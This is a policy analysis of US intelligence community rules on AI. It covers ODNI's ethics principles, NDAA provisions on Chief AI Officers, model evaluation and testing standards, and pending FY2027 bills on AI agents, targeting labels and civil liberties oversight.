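- Respect the law and act with integrity, including by protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- Be transparent about AI, as far as security and the law allow, and hold people accountable for its results.
- Be objective and equitable, which means looking for bias and reducing it.
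- Keep people at the center, and apply human judgment above all where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights.
- Make AI secure, reliable and hard for an adversary to manipulate.
- Draw on current science, including research from outside the government.

A companion framework turns these commitments into questions for the people who buy, build and run AI. Suppose a program manager at the NGA wants software that finds missile launchers in satellite images. In substance, the framework would have the manager ask:

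- What is the goal, and could a method without AI reach it at lower risk?
- Which laws and policies apply, and have the agency's lawyers and civil liberties officers looked at the project?
- At what point does a person check the output, and who is accountable if it is wrong?
- Could the training images skew the results, for instance because few of them show snow?
- How will the agency test the software, and does it know which version it tested?
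- Can an analyst find out why the software flagged a particular image?
- When will someone review the system again, and who maintains it until then?

These are sensible questions, and a project would probably be safer if its manager answered them honestly. But ODNI offered the framework as a guide and left the answers to the manager's judgment. The framework sets no maximum error rate, doesn't require an outsider to approve the answers, and has no penalty for managers who answer badly or ignore it. One argument for this flexibility is that software that translates foreign newspapers doesn't need the same scrutiny as software that finds targets.

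### How the principles entered the law

Section 6702 of the FY2023 act, now 50 U.S.C. 3334m, gave the principles some legal weight. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*, the DNI must set policies on AI "to accelerate and increase" its adoption. The DNI must ensure that those policies are consistent with the 2020 principles and framework, and with any others the DNI develops on documenting, auditing or evaluating AI.

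The section places the duty on the DNI and applies to the DNI's own policies, so it does not directly require the NGA's missile software to meet the principles. It also allows for "any successor guidance", so a DNI could replace the principles with weaker ones, without a vote in Congress, and still comply.

The same official therefore has to speed up the use of AI and keep it ethical. These aims are often compatible, because analysts are more likely to use a tool they trust. They conflict when a careful test would delay a tool that an agency wants now, and section 6702 does not specify which aim should come first. The section is more concrete about adoption. For example, it has the DNI advise agencies on how to give enough priority in their budgets to AI and the data and computers it needs.

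Section 7513 of the FY2024 act moved the law from broad values toward specifics an auditor could check. It lists subjects that the DNI's policies must cover, including how agencies should evaluate their models' performance, when they should retrain or retire a model, and what documentation they should get from outside suppliers. The FY2025 act did not amend the section, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

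### From element leads to Chief AI Officers

Section 6702 also required the head of every element to pick a senior official to lead its AI work. These officials had to meet regularly with the DNI. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), Section 6602(a) of the FY2026 act renamed them Chief AI Officers. It also gave each of them "lead responsibility", where the earlier text had called the lead only "responsible".

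The new title may help an officer persuade colleagues who run budgets and networks to listen, but the duties changed little. The officer still oversees and coordinates AI efforts, including by bringing together the purchasing, technology, staffing and money "necessary for the adoption" of AI. Section 6602(c) adds the duty to adopt a policy that promotes sharing code and models with other elements. The job description in the law does not mention ethics or civil liberties, and the law does not give the officer power to stop a project. An agency head may grant that power, but the statute alone gives a Chief AI Officer a stronger mandate to expand the use of AI than to restrain it.

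In section 6602(e), Congress requires the head of each element to track and evaluate the AI that the element buys or builds. The evaluation must cover efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. This is the closest the law comes to a direct ethical requirement for each agency, and unlike the duty to measure adoption, it covers all 18 elements.

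However, the subsection does not define any of the eight qualities, set a date for the first evaluation or require a report to Congress. An agency can measure efficacy by counting errors, but "appropriateness" is too vague to measure without a definition.

The joint explanatory statement, which the Senate Intelligence Committee published, fills part of the gap. The two committees think that agencies should at a minimum take four steps:

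1. Record where the data used to train, adjust or run a system came from, to the extent that the information is readily available.
2. Keep testing the system, the supplier's product and the measures meant to control risk, including in real-world conditions.
3. Set conditions for retraining a system or taking it out of use.
4. Monitor it after the contract award closely enough to judge whether it achieves its documented purpose, where that suits the product.

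The third step is probably the most useful because it makes an agency decide in advance what counts as failure. If the NGA commits beforehand to withdrawing its software for missing more than one launcher in 20, managers will find it harder to excuse a bad result later. The first step is the easiest to evade because a company can make the information not readily available by keeping its training data secret.

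The committees also said, though only as their "sense", that agencies should, as far as practicable, avoid any publicly available model "found to contain" information on US persons that its vendor obtained unlawfully. The statement does not specify who would make that finding. A court might, but lawsuits over training data can take years, and an agency would have to check the model to find such information itself. The statement also does not cover information that a vendor bought lawfully from a data broker, however sensitive.

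### Standards for public models

Section 6603 of the FY2026 act extends the DNI's AI policies to public models on classified networks. It also requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, or another officer the DNI picks, to set shared standards for testing models "in proportion to risk" (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The standards must include benchmarks and methods for common uses, such as machine translation and two ways of recognizing objects in images.

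Those uses are easier to test because a translation or a labeled image can usually be compared with a correct answer. Much of the work agencies might give a frontier model has no such answer. An analyst who has a model summarize 500 reports on a foreign army cannot easily tell what it left out. The list is not exhaustive, so the officer could write standards for such work too, but the section sets no deadline for any of the standards.

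Under the section's last provision, which concerns political slant, nothing in the new provisions on public models and testing authorizes an intelligence officer to direct a vendor to make a model favor a viewpoint. This stops an officer from using the testing standards as a pretext for such a request, but it does not forbid the same request under some other authority or set a penalty for making one. ETO AGORA's summary describes the provision more broadly, as a ban on these requests.

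### A post that the law mentions but has not created

Sections 6602 and 6603 both assign duties to a Chief AI Officer of the Intelligence Community, who would serve all the agencies. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence under President Biden, designated such an officer. But Federal News Network reported in July 2026 that no statute creates the post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it.

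A vacancy would cause problems. The DNI can assign the testing standards to someone else, but the law names no one besides this officer to set standards for the secure environments where agencies try out models before buying them. The work on identifying reusable AI systems, due by December 18, 2026, also requires coordination with the officer.

The FY2027 House bill would establish the post in law and place it inside ODNI. The officer would be the DNI's chief adviser on AI and lead community-wide strategies for adopting it. That would fix the oddest feature of the current arrangement and prevent a future DNI from quietly letting the job lapse. The bill doesn't settle whether the officer should promote AI or police it, though its description of the job leans toward promotion.

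The Senate bill approaches the matter from the other side. It has no section creating the post, yet it would give the officer several new jobs, mostly to do with control. In the text that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026, section 703 would have the officer:

- review the tests that each element uses and make sure they keep up with what the systems can do;
- set up a way, within 180 days, to track security incidents that compromise AI systems; and
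- examine whether agencies should mark intelligence that AI has generated or substantially changed.

The two bills would work well together, because the House bill would create the officer's position and the Senate bill would add duties that balance the push for adoption. If only the Senate's version became law, Congress would be adding duties to a position that may be vacant. The Senate bill would also abolish the position of the intelligence community's chief data officer, who might otherwise help track AI-generated information.

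Section 703 also addresses AI agents, systems that choose and carry out their own actions toward a goal. The DNI would have a year to review whether the intelligence community's access controls can handle them, including whether officials can trace each action to a cleared person for whom the agent acted. Until then, the DNI could not let outside departments use the community's information in their own agents. This temporary ban is unusually strict for this area of law, though it would not stop the intelligence agencies from using agents. After the review, the DNI would write guidance and consider requiring logs of what agents do and ways to reverse unauthorized actions.

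The Senate's rules on targeting would do the most to identify who answers for a particular result. Suppose the NGA's software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, and the error reaches an officer planning a strike. Under section 706, the software's output would carry a label naming the system, the task it performed and a person to contact, such as the agency's Chief AI Officer. It would have to stay visible as the information moved between agencies. The officer could then ask how often the software makes that mistake. Today the NGA's director must track the software's performance, but section 6602 does not ensure that the person relying on the result knows AI produced it.

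Both bills would also expand the NSA's AI Security Center, which protects AI from foreign spies and saboteurs. Section 411 of the House Intelligence Committee's FY2026 bill addressed the center's work, and section 6601 of the final act has the center write security guidance, including on theft. The committee says its FY2027 bill would "codify and expand" the center's role. The FY2025 act already established the center, so the expansion is presumably the main change. The Senate bill would add a three-year pilot program for sharing threat intelligence with AI companies and a test-bed where outside researchers could examine models before release, with the makers' consent. The pilot program could not set standards for developing or using AI. The center would therefore help agencies protect their models but would not judge whether the agencies use them properly.

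### Rules from the White House

A president can impose rules on the agencies more quickly than Congress can, and can remove them just as quickly. President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, with a framework that was much firmer than ODNI's principles. The framework prohibited some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep a yearly inventory. A Chief AI Officer could waive some of these safeguards.

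The memorandum's standing is now doubtful. It grew out of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Three days later, Trump told officials to review actions taken under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with a new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. Revoking the order did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but the review covered it, so its prohibitions may not last.

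The Senate bill offers indirect evidence that some executive rules remain. Section 705 would require advance reports on any "high-impact" use of AI "as that term is defined under policies of the executive branch", so its drafters evidently thought a definition existed. The bill doesn't name the policy, however, and the term appears in both the 2024 framework and the White House budget office's April 2025 rules for federal agencies, which exclude national security systems. An agency that wanted to report less could dispute which definition applies. Another part of the bill would direct the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's revoked order, which suggests that even the bill's drafters have trouble keeping up with the executive rules.

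The statute's requirements apply whatever happens to the memorandum. Section 6702 ties the DNI's policies to the 2020 principles or their successor, and section 6602(e) requires agency heads to evaluate their AI. Older law also applies, so an agency that may not collect certain information about Americans may not use AI to collect it.

Jay Clayton, who succeeded Gabbard as DNI, has also taken on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy while also leading the intelligence community. His second role could bring more presidential support for the community's AI rules, which the DNI writes. But it also leaves him less time to work on them, and fast adoption is likely to count as success in that role.

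### The civil liberties critique

The American Civil Liberties Union argued in October 2024 that the Biden memorandum's safeguards fell short. It wanted more transparency, independent oversight, and a way for people to hold agencies accountable when AI gets something wrong about them. The criticism applies even more strongly to the statutes, which have no list of forbidden uses. If an AI system wrongly links a traveler to a terrorist group, the traveler may never learn that AI played a part, and neither the 2020 principles nor section 6702 sets out a way to complain.

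Each agency also evaluates its own AI under section 6602(e), and the Senate's proposed reports would depend partly on the agencies' own inventories. A use would normally count as "novel" if it was missing from the agency's inventory, broke a restriction recorded there or was high-impact. An agency with a broadly worded inventory would therefore have fewer novel uses to report. Because the reports would come every 180 days, an agency could also think of a use and begin it between reports.

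The public would see little of this, because the reports on novel uses would all be classified. The Senate asked for an unclassified report on targeting, with an optional classified annex, even though that subject is at least as sensitive. The same approach seems workable for novel uses.

ODNI's principles commit the agencies to being transparent within the limits of security and the law. Security is a persuasive reason to withhold details of individual systems. If the NGA disclosed that its software misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, foreign armies would use that netting to hide them. The argument is much weaker for totals, because an adversary would gain little from knowing how many high-impact AI uses an agency has or how often it waived a safeguard.

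The House committee says it watches the agencies on the public's behalf. When it approved the FY2027 bill, Crawford said the committee had a "heightened responsibility" for rigorous oversight because the agencies work out of public view. Committee oversight is a reasonable substitute for public scrutiny if members can raise whatever troubles them. Inspectors general also check the agencies' work, though they report mainly to the agencies and Congress.

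Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, doubt that their own committee still meets that standard. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), they objected that the markup had not allowed necessary debate on certain classified activities. Wyden added that the majority had refused to vote on two amendments to the classified annex, and that the bill would end Senate confirmation of the top lawyers at the CIA and ODNI. He was not writing about AI, but agencies must evaluate whether their AI is lawful, and those lawyers would have a large say in that evaluation. The House committee did vote on a Democratic amendment to its own annex in 2025.

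The House committee can also try to withhold money when an agency fails to report to Congress. In July 2026 it adopted an amendment by Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, that would withhold part of ODNI's funding until Congress receives overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. The committee's summary of the bill mentions no such condition for AI. Members could add one for the evaluations that section 6602(e) requires, but they would first have to require the agencies to submit those evaluations.
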